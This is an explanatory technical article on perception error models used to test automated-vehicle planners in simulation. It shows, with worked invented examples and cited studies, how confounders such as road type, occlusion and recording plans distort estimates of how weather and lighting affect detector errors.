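# Confounders in learned models of perception errors: weather, lighting, occlusion and the data behind them

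## Perception error models and the conditions they depend on

An automated vehicle's perception system consists of sensors and the software that turns their signals into a list of objects with positions and types. The sensors may be cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Other software, called the planner, uses the list to compute a path and a speed. The list contains errors, such as a car placed two metres from its true position or a cyclist who is missing for a second. A perception error model imitates these errors statistically. It takes the ground truth, the best available record of what was in the scene, and returns what a particular perception system would plausibly have reported. Developers use these models to test planners in simulation.

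Perception errors vary with the conditions. A perception system is much more likely to miss a car 80 m away, half hidden behind a van in the rain, than the same car 15 m ahead in clear daylight. An error model therefore needs to include the conditions as well as the positions of objects, and its builders have to learn from recorded drives how much each condition matters. This is difficult mostly because conditions rarely vary one at a time in recorded drives.

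### What counts as an error

Fitting a perception error model starts with recordings that have been labelled with ground truth. In *Performance Testing for Robotic Systems*, a patent application from the British company Five AI, Redford, Walker and colleagues (2022) describe how human annotators fitted 3D boxes to the road users in each video frame, using camera images, stereo depth and lidar together. The team assumed these boxes were accurate enough to serve as ground truth, so any annotation mistake enters the model as a perception error.

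Software then matches the reported objects to the annotated ones in each frame. For each matched pair, the position error is the difference between the reported and true centres. An unmatched annotated object is a false negative, and an unmatched reported object is a false positive. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) adds misclassification, such as a cyclist reported as a pedestrian, and groups errors in size and orientation with errors in position.

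The pairing rule affects how errors are classified. Redford and colleagues accepted a pair only if the overlap of the two boxes was at least half of their combined extent. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, accepted pairs up to 10 m apart. A car reported 6 m to the side of its true position counts as one large position error under the 10 m rule, but as a false negative and a false positive under the overlap rule.

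In Five AI's data, which came from a single London roundabout, the detector found 44,588 object instances, missed 51,925 and reported 1,338 that did not exist. The 54% miss rate includes objects so distant that a person would struggle to pick them out. It falls to 28% within 50 m and 9% within 20 m. False positives are far rarer, and most error models leave them out. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021), also from Five AI, explains that its model cannot produce them because it works through the true objects one at a time, so a planner tested on such a model never encounters a false positive.

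### Why testers leave out the sensors

Road testing alone takes too long. Redford and colleagues put the target at no more than one error in ten million driving decisions across the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. At 20 miles per hour and one decision every two seconds, that is one error in roughly 100,000 miles. A convincing test would need many times that distance, and every change to the perception software requires more testing.

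The simplest option in simulation is to give the planner the true positions of everything. In *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving*, a paper from Volvo Cars and partners, Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) warn that such "ideal sensing" makes safety assessments too optimistic. A more demanding option is to render the sensor signals and run the real perception software on them. However, Redford and colleagues describe the neural networks that detect objects in images as extremely sensitive to detailed image statistics, so a rendered street that looks perfect to a person may still produce different detections from the real one. Radar is even harder to simulate, because its returns depend on materials, on exact shapes and on multiple reflections that nobody models well.

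*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways simulation can mislead engineers. It can give false confidence, where the simulator is easier than reality and hides real failures, or cause false alarms, where engineers investigate simulated failures that never occur on the road. Rendering is also slow. According to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), rendering and image processing slow simulation by an order of magnitude.

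That paper also argues for skipping the sensors, because a substitute that makes the same errors as the real perception system in the same situation is enough for assessing risk. Sadeghi and colleagues tried this with two lidar detectors in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and cut computing time by a factor of 20 while the simulated vehicle behaved much as before. Their comparison used only simulated lidar, so it shows that the substitute imitates the detector in CARLA, but not whether it would do so on real roads. Piazzoni and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that properly validating a model fitted to real data would require physical driving tests. They describe checking that the errors have the right size and distribution as a simpler but weaker alternative.

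A perception error model removes the need to render realistic rain, but it has to represent accurately how rain affects perception errors.

### Two notations for the same model

Piazzoni and colleagues set out their definition in 2020 and kept it in 2023:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

W is the true world, a list of the objects around the vehicle, E is the perception error, and DP is the driving policy, or planner. The vehicle's response is R = DP(W + E), so an error matters only through its effect on what the planner does. The plus sign is used loosely, because a false negative removes an object from the list, which adding an error to a position cannot do.

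Redford and colleagues write p(e|t,c), the probability that the perception system reports e, given the ground truth t and the conditions c. The letters invite confusion: e here is the whole report, while E above is only the error in it. In the simplest case

e = t + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Σ(c))

which means that the report equals the truth plus bell-shaped noise. The noise averages zero and has a spread, Σ, that depends on the conditions. Fog could widen the spread, for instance, while the true position t stays where it is. For misses, the same notation yields a probability of detection that rises or falls with c.

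To fit the model, its builders run the perception system over recorded drives, subtract the true value from each reported value, label each error with the conditions c at that moment, and tune the parameters until the model's distribution matches the errors. Redford and colleagues list candidates for c that include occlusion (when something nearer to the sensor hides an object), lighting, weather, season, distance, speed, position in the field of view and the number of objects nearby.

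The simplest way to account for conditions is to split the data and fit a separate model to each part. If light and weather are each marked good or poor, that makes four models. In 2023, Piazzoni and colleagues used a much finer division. They split the surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, combined those zones with four levels of visibility, and estimated seven numbers for every cell. Out to 100 m, such a grid has 480 cells, and adding rain and darkness as yes-or-no conditions raises that to 1,920. Redford and colleagues say that a model needs a large number of recordings for every set of conditions it is to handle, which for a car that drives without human backup means the whole operational design domain. Where recordings are missing, Piazzoni and colleagues give the empty cell the average of its neighbours. This is statistically sensible, but the model then returns a definite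 figure even for conditions with no recordings.

### One car through the simulator

As an invented example for that 2023 model, a simulated car is 34 m ahead and 5 degrees to the left, and a van covers half of it. The simulator stores the car's exact position and can calculate the fraction that is visible. These values select one cell of the model, the 30–40 m ring at 40–60% visibility.

The cell first determines whether the car appears on the list. It stores two probabilities because detection depends on the previous step. For example, a car detected at the last step might have a 0.95 probability of staying detected, and a missed one a 0.30 probability of reappearing. Here the car was already on the list, and the random draw keeps it there. The model then draws the position error as a ratio for distance and a difference for angle, in this case 1.04 and half a degree. The planner therefore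 receives a car at 35.4 m, about 1.4 m farther away than the real one, and may brake slightly late. The vehicle moves, the simulator computes the new ground truth, and the cycle repeats. Testers repeat each scenario many times because in another run the first draw may drop the car from the list, leaving the planner with an empty lane.

Piazzoni and colleagues used the open-source driving software Apollo to simulate a pedestrian stepping out in front of the vehicle, with 500 runs for each sensor arrangement. With errors modelled on a camera alone, the vehicle came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. It never came that close with errors modelled on lidar, or on camera, lidar and radar together. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not register the coming collision. A comparison of detection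 rates would have missed this problem. Redford and colleagues add a useful check for such failures, which involves rerunning the same scenario on the ground truth. If the vehicle still behaves incorrectly, the perception errors were not the cause.

In 2026, Fei and colleagues modeled camera errors in fog, rain and darkness. They argue that rendering is too resource-intensive for the huge numbers of scenario variations that regulators and safety-rating bodies are beginning to demand. Short dropouts in the dark barely changed how the test vehicle braked for a stationary car, but it braked unnecessarily when the model merged two vehicles into one wide object during a lane change. The model's error probabilities are based on physical reasoning and engineering assumptions and have not yet been calibrated against real sensor data, so the runs show how a planner reacts to such errors but not how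 often they happen.

In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the W + E form in control theory. They split the error into random switching (such as a detector losing an object), noise and bounded bias, then derive conditions under which a car following another keeps its tracking error within bounds.

### Why a deterministic detector gets a random model

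Most of these models draw random numbers, even though the detector they imitate may be deterministic, giving the same output every time it receives the same image. The randomness stands in for information that affects the detector's output but is missing from the model's input. The detector receives a full image with millions of pixel values, while the model receives only a few values, such as position, size, and perhaps an occlusion level and a weather label. If contrast is not among them, a white car against a dark hedge and a black car against a black wall, both at 34 m, can have identical inputs. The model can then only reproduce the range of detector outputs recorded for such cars. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) also attributes the randomness to information missing from the model's input.

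*GAS* (2022), a method for building fast substitutes of this kind, ran the perception network on at least 350 images for each true vehicle state and recorded the mean and variance of the outputs. The variance therefore combines the effects of everything that differed between the images.

Hidden circumstances, such as a car's black paint, also tend to last from one frame to the next, so errors persist. Redford and colleagues found that the position error in one frame strongly resembled the error in the frame before. Their detection pipeline processed each pair of camera images separately and carried no memory, so the resemblance had to come from the inputs.

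The spread in p(e|t,c) therefore depends on both the detector and the recordings, because p(e|t,c) averages over any factors that c omits, weighted by how often they occurred in the recorded drives. If most of the black cars in the data were recorded at night, the model's error estimate for night partly reflects the detector's errors on black cars.

### Two meanings of "confounder"

Redford and colleagues call every variable in c a "confounder", using the word for any variable in the model that represents a physical condition. They note that in statistics it can mean a variable that "causally influences both a dependent and an independent variable". From here on, "condition variable" means a recorded physical condition on which the error model's output depends. "Confounder" has its strict statistical meaning of a variable that influences both the condition under study and the error, and so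 distorts the apparent link between them.

A variable can be a confounder, a condition variable, or both. When estimating how much occlusion raises the miss rate, distance is a confounder because distant cars are more likely to be occluded and distance also causes misses by itself. It is also a condition variable if the model takes it as an input. Time of day can affect both lighting and, through traffic density, occlusion. If nobody recorded it, it is a confounder but not a condition variable. Lighting that a tester sets at random in a simulator can be a condition variable without being a confounder, because it may change the miss rate but is unrelated to occlusion.

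In one example in the application, Redford and colleagues suggest that a cyclist's intention to turn left could serve as a variable. Perhaps cyclists about to turn behave in some way that makes them harder to detect. They argue that the builders need not find out what that behaviour is, as long as they can label the intention consistently in both the recordings and the simulation. This is right for prediction, provided the simulated cyclists resemble the recorded ones, because any variable that is correlated with errors will improve the forecast, whatever the reason for the correlation.

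Testers need more than a forecast, however. Redford and colleagues propose running one scenario several times with different values of c. A tester who adds rain but keeps the traffic, light and distances the same needs to know the effect of rain itself. The fitted p(e|t,c) gives that effect only if nothing else that tended to accompany rain in the recordings has affected the estimate.

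## How a dataset can make the wrong condition look responsible

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how rain affects a camera-based detector and has 2,000 labeled objects, half from dry drives and half from rainy ones. Each object was either on an open road or on a crowded street.

| | Open roads | Crowded streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 of 200 missed (5%) | 240 of 800 missed (30%) | 250 of 1,000 missed (25%) |
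| Rain | 72 of 900 missed (8%) | 40 of 100 missed (40%) | 112 of 1,000 missed (11.2%) |

Rain raises the detector's miss rate from 5% to 8% on open roads and from 30% to 40% on crowded streets. Across all roads, however, the detector missed 25% of objects in dry weather and only 11.2% in rain. A developer who looked only at the weather would conclude that rain more than halves the miss rate.

The arithmetic and the labels are correct. Four in five of the dry objects came from crowded streets, where the detector misses many objects in any weather, and nine in ten of the rainy objects came from open roads, where it misses few. The last column therefore mostly compares crowded streets with open roads. A smaller imbalance could still mislead, because if only a quarter of the dry objects had come from crowded streets, the overall miss rates in dry weather and rain would have been almost identical,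 and rain would have seemed harmless.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes a well-known case, graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, yet four of the six largest departments admitted a larger share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

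### The path through the collection plan

Suppose the developer's team had planned two recording campaigns, one mostly in a city centre during a dry June and one mostly on country roads during a wet November. The plan then decided both the weather and the road type in the recordings. Road type affects misses because vans and parked cars on crowded streets hide other objects. With an arrow for each direct influence, the connection looks like this:

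weather ← collection plan → road type → occlusion → miss

Rain also causes misses directly (weather → miss), because drops and spray degrade the image. The developer wants to measure this effect, but the recorded miss rates mix it with the connection through the plan. Statisticians call that connection a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the condition under study. Strictly speaking, the plan is the confounder, since road type doesn't influence the weather. But the plan affects misses through road type, so comparing objects on the same type of road removes the distortion.

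Hardt and Recht distinguish between observing and acting. Accident records can show whether 16-year-old drivers crash more often than 18-year-olds, but they are less direct evidence of whether raising the legal driving age by two years would prevent crashes. The 18-year-olds may also have more driving experience, and those who started late may be unusually cautious or live where traffic is different.

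The notation for an action is do(rain), meaning that someone sets the weather to rain and leaves everything else to run as before. Hardt and Recht explain it by writing a causal model as a short program. For the invented data, the program would have four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the June or the November campaign.
2. Set the weather to dry for June and to rain for November.
3. Draw the road type, with an 80% chance of a crowded street in June and 10% in November.
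4. Draw whether the detector misses the object, using the miss rate for that weather and road type.

If the developer runs this program many times and keeps only the rainy objects, 11.2% of them are misses. If the developer instead changes step 2 so that it always rains, the June campaign still goes to the city centre, 45% of all objects are on crowded streets, and the miss rate is 22.4%. Hardt and Recht define confounding as a disagreement between the result of an observation, such as selecting the rainy objects, and the result of an intervention, such as changing step 2.

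### The adjustment formula

Nobody can repeat June with rain, but the developer can calculate the 22.4% from the existing recordings. With W for the weather and R for the road type, the adjustment formula is

P(miss | do(W = w)) = Σᵣ P(miss | W = w, R = r) × P(R = r)

The developer multiplies the miss rate on each type of road in weather w by that road type's share of all recorded objects, then adds up the results. The recordings contain 1,100 objects on open roads (55%) and 900 on crowded streets (45%).

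Dry: 0.55 × 5% + 0.45 × 30% = 16.25%

Rain: 0.55 × 8% + 0.45 × 40% = 22.4%

Rain therefore raises the miss rate by 6.15 percentage points. The misleading rates of 25% and 11.2% come from the same four miss rates, weighted differently. Their weights are P(R = r | W = w), the road mix within each kind of weather, whereas the formula uses one road mix for both.

The 6.15 points apply only to that mix. For a vehicle that meets 90% of its objects on crowded streets, the formula gives 27.5% in dry weather and 36.8% in rain, a difference of 9.3 points. An error model should therefore store the four rates separately, so testers can apply them to any mix of roads.

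Some common statistical models combine the effects of rain on different road types into one estimate. A linear regression with one coefficient for rain and one for road type, fitted to these 2,000 objects, would add about 5.5 points for rain on every road, although the true increase is 3 points on open roads and 10 on crowded streets. Statisticians call this difference between roads effect modification, and they usually handle it by adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of rain vary with the road.

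In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025) checked whether a benchmark in the CARLA simulator applied the right penalties to driving systems. Hitting another vehicle should multiply the score by 0.60, but for one driving system, a regression without an interaction term estimated the factor at 0.48, so a correct penalty looked like a bug. With the term, the regression gave exactly 0.60.

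### What adjustment requires

The formula works only if someone has recorded the confounder, or another variable that blocks the confounding path. If the labels do not include road type, the developer has only the last column of the table. Collecting ten times as many drives on the same plan would then give the same misleading 11.2%, with a narrower margin of error.

Another label can sometimes substitute for a missing one. If annotators graded occlusion but not road type, the developer could compare objects with the same occlusion. This removes the distortion if crowded streets cause misses only through occlusion. If visual clutter or closely packed pedestrians also cause misses, part of the distortion remains.

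Coarse labels cause a similar problem. If the rainy drives on "crowded" streets took place on the quieter of those streets, comparing only crowded streets still makes rain look less harmful than it is. Weather labels also depend on where the threshold is set. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) report in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* that American meteorologists define heavy rain as more than 7.6 mm in an hour, while the German weather service sets the limit at 10 mm. They warn that an unsuitable threshold can hide a real causal effect.

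A missing confounder does not always matter much. In another test, Foster and colleagues estimated how much real time CARLA needs to compute one second of simulated driving. The numbers of pedestrians and other vehicles could have confounded the estimate, and the software did not normally record them. For one driving system, the team modified the code to record these counts and estimated 4.523 seconds with adjustment for them and 4.522 without. They could not have known that the difference was negligible until they had the counts.

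The formula also requires every relevant combination of conditions to occur in the data, which statisticians call positivity. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025), a guide to causal inference from observational data, distinguishes impossible combinations from those that are possible but rare or absent from the data. Rain inside a long tunnel is impossible, so it needs no miss rate, but rain on a crowded street is possible and does need one. If the November campaign had not covered crowded streets, the formula would have had no miss rate for that combination. A model that filled the gap with the average of the neighbouring cells, 30% and 8%, would have returned 19%, less than half the true rate.

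Cells with few objects also make estimates imprecise. The 40% miss rate in the example is based on 100 objects, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%. This one cell accounts for roughly three quarters of the statistical variance in the estimated effect of rain, and the interval around the 6.15-point estimate runs from about 1 to 11 points. The uncertainty would be greater if many of the 100 objects were the same few cars in successive video frames, because errors persist from frame to frame.

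Koopmann and colleagues see the same difficulty in traffic recordings from camera drones, which may contain very little rain or strong wind. They suggest controlling some conditions during data collection to obtain enough examples of rare combinations. This is practical because the recordings do not have to contain each combination as often as real traffic does. A team could record extra footage of crowded streets in the rain, provided it took the real frequencies for the formula from another source.

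### Mediators and common effects

Adjusting for common causes, such as the collection plan, works. Adjusting for every variable in the dataset can introduce new errors if some of those variables are consequences of the condition under study.

A mediator is a variable through which a condition has its effect. Suppose that on open roads, rain leaves drops on the camera lens half the time, and that the detector misses 5% of objects through a clear lens and 11% through a wet one. The miss rate in rain is then 8%, as in the table. A developer who compares only images taken through a clear lens will find a miss rate of 5% in both dry weather and rain. This adjustment removes the effect the developer wanted to measure, and may lead them to conclude that rain is harmless.

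Road type could be a mediator under a different recording policy. Suppose there had been no separate campaigns, and the test manager had sent the cars to open roads whenever it rained. Rain would then have caused the change of road. All the numbers in the table could stay the same, but the overall rates of 25% and 11.2% would correctly describe the total effect of rain under that policy, because rain would keep the cars away from the streets where the detector does badly. A tester interested in rain on a particular street would still need the separate rates.

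*Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) makes the same distinction with two medical examples. When researchers compare treatments for kidney stones, stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, so they should trust the results within each size group. When a treatment works by changing blood pressure, they should trust the overall result. Researchers can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, concludes that statistical criteria are inadequate for causal analysis.

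A common effect, or collider, is a variable that two others both influence. Suppose engineers archive every object from rainy drives, but only the misses and a tenth of the successful detections from dry drives. From 1,000 dry objects on open roads, they would keep all 50 misses and 95 of the 950 detections. This would raise the miss rate among dry objects from 5% to 34% in the archive, compared with 8% for rain. Weather and misses both affect whether an object enters the archive, so anyone who uses it has already conditioned on a common effect, perhaps without knowing it. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) uses the term "collider bias" for both this kind of selection and statistical adjustment.

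*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable precedes the condition under study. For example, a team might assign a second safety driver if the forecast is wet or if a camera has been giving trouble. The second driver affects neither the rain nor the detector. But among drives with two safety drivers, the dry ones are mostly those with a faulty camera, so rain again appears to reduce misses. This bias would not arise if the team didn't adjust for the number of drivers.

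*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, recommends adjusting for common causes but not for mediators, common effects or their consequences. Following this advice requires assumptions about what causes what, and if those assumptions are wrong, the adjustment may be wrong too.

### When a good prediction is enough

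Someone who only wants to forecast errors can ignore most of these distinctions. If the simulated scenes have the same mix as the recordings, mostly crowded when dry and mostly open when wet, a model conditioned only on weather produces the right overall miss rates of 25% in dry weather and 11.2% in wet. It still puts some of the misses on the wrong roads, so adding road type would improve it.

*Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) points out that even a common effect can help with prediction. Hard braking may follow from a wet road or from a pedestrian detected too late, so a record of it could help a model guess where misses occurred. But hard braking would be a poor variable to hold constant when measuring the effect of rain.

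The situation changes when a tester sets the conditions by hand. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), for instance, varied the weather and the occlusion of a stop sign in CARLA while keeping the vehicle's speed and route the same. Suppose a tester does something similar with an error model, running a crowded street scene in dry weather and then in rain. The weather-only model returns miss rates of 25% and 11.2%, but the true rates are 30% and 40%. Of 1,000 simulated objects in the rain, the model would withhold about 112 from the planner instead of 400. The vehicle would probably drive better in the rain than in the dry, and the tester could wrongly conclude that rain is not a problem for it.

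This error is easy to overlook because the simulation looks like a controlled experiment. Foster and colleagues assume that inputs chosen by a tester share no common cause with the outcome, and they had no confounders to adjust for when they compared two car models in CARLA. Rain that a tester switches on also shares no common cause with the outcome. But the developer had already introduced the confounding by fitting the error model to drives in which rain and road type were linked, and controlling the simulator cannot remove it.

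Redford and colleagues use one model, p(e|t,c), for both prediction and intervention. If rain is the only condition in c, the fitted model describes real rainy scenes, including whatever else usually accompanies rain. A tester who changes c by hand, however, is intervening. The two uses give the same answer only if c includes enough of the other conditions to block every back-door path. In the invented example, adding road type is enough, and the model then correctly returns 40%.

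Mediators, such as the drops that rain leaves on a lens, can also mislead a tester. If a model takes both rain and drops as inputs, and the tester turns on rain in a simulator that leaves the lens dry, even an entirely accurate model will return the miss rate for rain with a clear lens. The simulator has to wet the lens as often as real rain would.

Developers can also confuse the two questions when they look for the cause of a miss. In *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee and colleagues (2023) built a Bayesian network, which links variables through conditional probabilities, to study false negatives. Under the heading of causal inference, they set the network to "false negative", read off the probabilities of heavy occlusion and of daylight, and concluded that heavy occlusion had the greater impact. But these probabilities also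 depend on how common each condition was in the recordings and which other conditions occurred with it. In the invented data, 250 of the 362 misses happened in dry weather, so the same query would give a 69% probability of dry weather, although rain makes misses more likely on every road. Koopmann and colleagues explain that conditional probabilities alone cannot establish a causal effect.

A developer who has to predict what the detector will do when a tester changes the rain therefore needs to separate the effect of rain from the effects of conditions that usually occur with it. The developer can collect data in which road type hardly varies, or record many conditions and keep those that predict errors. The developer can also work out the causal structure before choosing variables, or change only the rain and measure the result. Of these methods, only keeping the conditions that predict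 errors does not directly address the effect of an intervention.

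## Restricting the data to similar conditions

The developer in the rain example could have avoided the misleading comparison by discarding every object from crowded streets. Comparing the remaining objects would have shown, without the adjustment formula, that rain adds 3 percentage points to the miss rate on open roads. Statisticians call this method restriction, which means removing a condition's influence by collecting or keeping only data in which that condition hardly varies. However, the developer would have learned nothing about crowded streets, where rain adds 10 points.

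Restriction works because a condition that does not vary cannot be correlated with anything. If every recording is dry, the weather cannot explain why the detector misses more of one group of objects than another. The developer also needs no model of how weather affects errors, so it doesn't matter how annotators define heavy rain or whether rain causes more errors on some roads than others. Each estimate can also use more of the recordings, because the developer does not have to divide them among separate cells for rain and darkness.

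The greatest advantage of restricting the data is that it can hold constant even conditions that nobody recorded, whereas adjustment needs labels. Recordings from one place in one season share the same trees, road surface and street furniture, so the developer does not have to label these or even think of them.

In unrestricted recordings, a perception system can appear to make fewer errors in harder conditions. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates an automatic labelling pipeline on 221,068 driving sequences, more than 2,500 hours of recordings. The pipeline missed 0.67% of traffic signs by day but only 0.17% at night, and 0.52% in clear weather but 0.27% in heavy snow. The paper suggests that the night figure is lower partly because the vehicles drove more slowly in the dark, so each sign appeared in more frames and the tracking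 software had more chances to find it. Comparing only drives at similar speeds would show how much of the day-night difference remains.

### The London roundabout

Redford and colleagues restricted their data to recordings from one roundabout in southeast London, on a regular test route, in similar weather. They say this minimises weather and sunlight as confounding factors and maximises the error model's expected performance on data collected in the same way. Good performance on such data is weaker support for the model than it may appear, because a model can predict errors well on more footage of the same roundabout while attributing them to the wrong conditions.

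The dataset contains about 5 minutes of footage from 15 traversals of the roundabout, or roughly 20 seconds each. Its 8,600 frames include 96,000 object instances, where an instance is one object in one frame. Cars make up 77% of the instances, vans 14%, pedestrians 6%, and a few smaller groups the rest.

The recordings are useful for studying occlusion because it varies a great deal in them. Of the 96,000 instances, 29% are fully visible, 43% are somewhat occluded and 28% are largely occluded. Each label is the more severe of two ratings. Annotators graded how much of the object was behind fixed parts of the scene, such as bushes and traffic lights, and software calculated how far the image rectangles around nearer road users overlapped the object's rectangle. The detector sometimes found objects labelled as fully occluded, because one rectangle can cover another completely while part of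 the car behind remains visible.

### Conditions that still vary

Keeping the weather constant does not separate distance from occlusion, so measuring the effect of occlusion still requires comparing objects at similar distances. Measuring the effect of distance among similarly occluded objects is also difficult, because the label "somewhat occluded" covers everything from 1% to 79% hidden. If the distant cars in this category are typically 70% hidden and the near ones 10%, anyone comparing cars within the category will attribute misses caused by occlusion to distance.

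Recording in only one place can even make the remaining conditions more strongly correlated. In an invented example, all 15 traversals take place at nine o'clock on clear mornings. The car turns as it goes round, and it faces the low sun at the same point each time. If the camera also points down the busiest approach road there, glare and heavy occlusion always occur together. No adjustment can separate their effects, because the data contain no glare without the busy road. At other times of day, the sun would have been in a different position, so the two would not always have coincided. Recording in similar sunlight therefore keeps the brightness roughly constant, but the angle between the camera and the sun still varies as the car turns.

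Distance has the same problem. Objects 60 m from a camera on a single roundabout appear in only a few places, perhaps always against the same dark trees. A model fitted to such data may attribute errors caused by the trees to distance, and its predictions will then be wrong on a road with a bright background.

Conditions described as "similar" can also vary a lot. For a method that separates the permanent parts of a street from passing traffic, *Memorize What Matters* (2024) selected ten drives with "similar weather conditions" from a larger dataset. Seven were on cloudy days, two on sunny days and one on a rainy day. That may be similar enough for mapping streets, but in an error model, one rainy drive is too little to measure the effect of rain and could still distort the estimated effect of occlusion if traffic was heavy that day. A developer who relies on restriction should set explicit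 limits on conditions such as rainfall, cloud cover and the height of the sun.

### How much evidence 15 traversals provide

The roundabout data contain much less evidence than the number of frames suggests. The camera recorded about 29 frames per second, and consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Redford and colleagues report that a missed object had a 0.98 probability of being missed again in the next frame, and a detected object had a 0.96 probability of being detected again.

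These two figures allow a rough estimate of the number of independent observations. If each detection result depends only on the one before, the correlation between consecutive results is

ρ = 0.98 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.94

and for long sequences, n correlated results carry about as much information as

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) ≈ 0.03n

independent ones. The 96,000 instances are therefore worth about 3,000. The 95% margin of error around the overall miss rate of 54% grows from 0.3 percentage points to 1.8. If a developer divides the data into 100 combinations of distance, direction and occlusion, each has the equivalent of about 30 observations on average.

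Even 3,000 is optimistic, because some causes of misses, such as a car's paint, last much longer than a few frames. About 5,800 instances (6%) are pedestrians, but a pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds accounts for nearly 290 of them. If that were typical, the dataset would contain only about 20 pedestrians. Conditions that stay constant throughout a traversal, such as dirt on the lens or the amount of cloud, provide at most 15 independent observations.

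This also affects testing. Redford and colleagues fitted their models to roughly half of the data and tested them on the rest. Splitting the data by whole traversals would put seven or eight in each half. If it were split by individual frames, both halves would contain almost identical images of the same car, and the model would look more accurate than it is.

### Why a constant condition disappears from the model

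A developer cannot use restricted data to find out whether the condition held constant affects perception errors. The algorithm that Redford and colleagues used to find relevant conditions compares each object with similar objects, and changes the weight of a condition only when the condition's value differs between them. If every object has the value "dry", the weight for weather stays at its initial value of zero. Regression has the same limitation because it cannot separate the effect of a constant condition from the overall average. Weather can therefore be missing from the finished model even if it affects perception errors.

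It probably is not, because other detectors' performance varies with weather and lighting. In example images from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector located cars, buses and trucks accurately on clear days. It found fewer objects in fog and fewer still in rain, and its results were least stable at night.

A model fitted only to dry recordings describes p(e|t,c) for dry weather, even if its notation does not mention weather. If a tester switches on rain in the simulator, the model has no input for it and keeps producing errors at the dry-weather rate. The planner may brake more gently on the wet road, but it still receives an object list with dry-weather errors. The simulation will look like a successful test in rain unless the software rejects scenarios outside the recorded conditions. The same applies to other kinds of road, which is why Redford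 and colleagues propose testing a roundabout model on highway scenes.

### Driving the same route in different weather

Developers can avoid much of this loss by matching their recordings, that is, by driving the same route in different weather. In the rain example, the June and November campaigns would have covered the city centre and the country roads in the same proportions. If 55% of the objects in each campaign had come from open roads, the developer could have calculated the adjusted miss rates, 16.25% in dry weather and 22.4% in rain, directly from the data without labelling the road type.

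For *Ithaca365*, Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022) drove a 15 km loop 40 times through a university campus, a town centre, a highway and rural areas. They built five matched sets of images, one each for sunny, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night conditions. Each set had 2,295 training images and 655 test images, with the same number from each location, and no test location was visible from a training location. The task was to mark the road in each image, including the parts under snow or behind cars. The score is the overlap between the marked road and the true road, as a percentage of their combined area. The table gives the scores of two networks trained only on sunny images.

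| Test images | Older network, beyond 30 m | Improved network, beyond 30 m | Improved network, within 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 49.0 | 57.3 | 95.5 |
| Cloudy | 44.0 | 51.7 | 92.0 |
| Rainy | 44.6 | 49.8 | 88.4 |
| Snowy | 40.6 | 47.0 | 88.7 |
| Night | 22.0 | 46.7 | 90.0 |

Differences in location or in the number of images cannot explain these drops. Beyond 30 m, the older network lost 27 points at night and the improved one lost 10.6, so an error model fitted to one network cannot be used to predict how darkness affects another. The training data matter at least as much as the choice of network. When the improved network was trained on night images instead, it scored 55.1 at night and 43.7 in sunshine. Most of the 10.6-point loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar images rather than from darkness. A developer who adds night recordings to a detector's training data would need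 to refit the error model.

Matched drives also improve the ground truth. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the annotator and the detector, nobody records a miss, and fog looks safer than it is. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues labeled the road in good weather and used lidar maps to transfer the labels to images of the same places in bad weather. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) gave annotators a clear-weather image of each scene and the original video to help them label regions they could not make out.

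ACDC contains 4,006 labelled images from Switzerland, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. The team restricted each recording to one of these conditions, so foggy recordings, for example, took place by day and without rain or snow. They also matched each recording by driving the same route in clear daylight and pairing the frames by GPS position. They kept the labelled images from each recording at least 20 seconds or 50 m apart, which avoids much of the repetition in the roundabout data.

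Matching can leave a confounder in place, as it did in the ACDC recordings. The camera was in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A rainy image therefore differs from its clear partner both in weather and in being taken through glass. For a vehicle whose camera is always behind the windscreen, the comparison could exaggerate the effect of rain. Each adverse recording is paired only with a clear one, so rainy and night recordings are not matched with each other. A segmentation network trained on ordinary clear-weather images scored 50.0 on the rainy images and 25.0 on the night images, but some of that gap may come from differences between the routes.

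*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests software meant to raise an alarm when camera images differ from those a system was trained on. It uses the clear images from ACDC's pairs as the normal case and the fog, night, rain and snow images as four separate tests.

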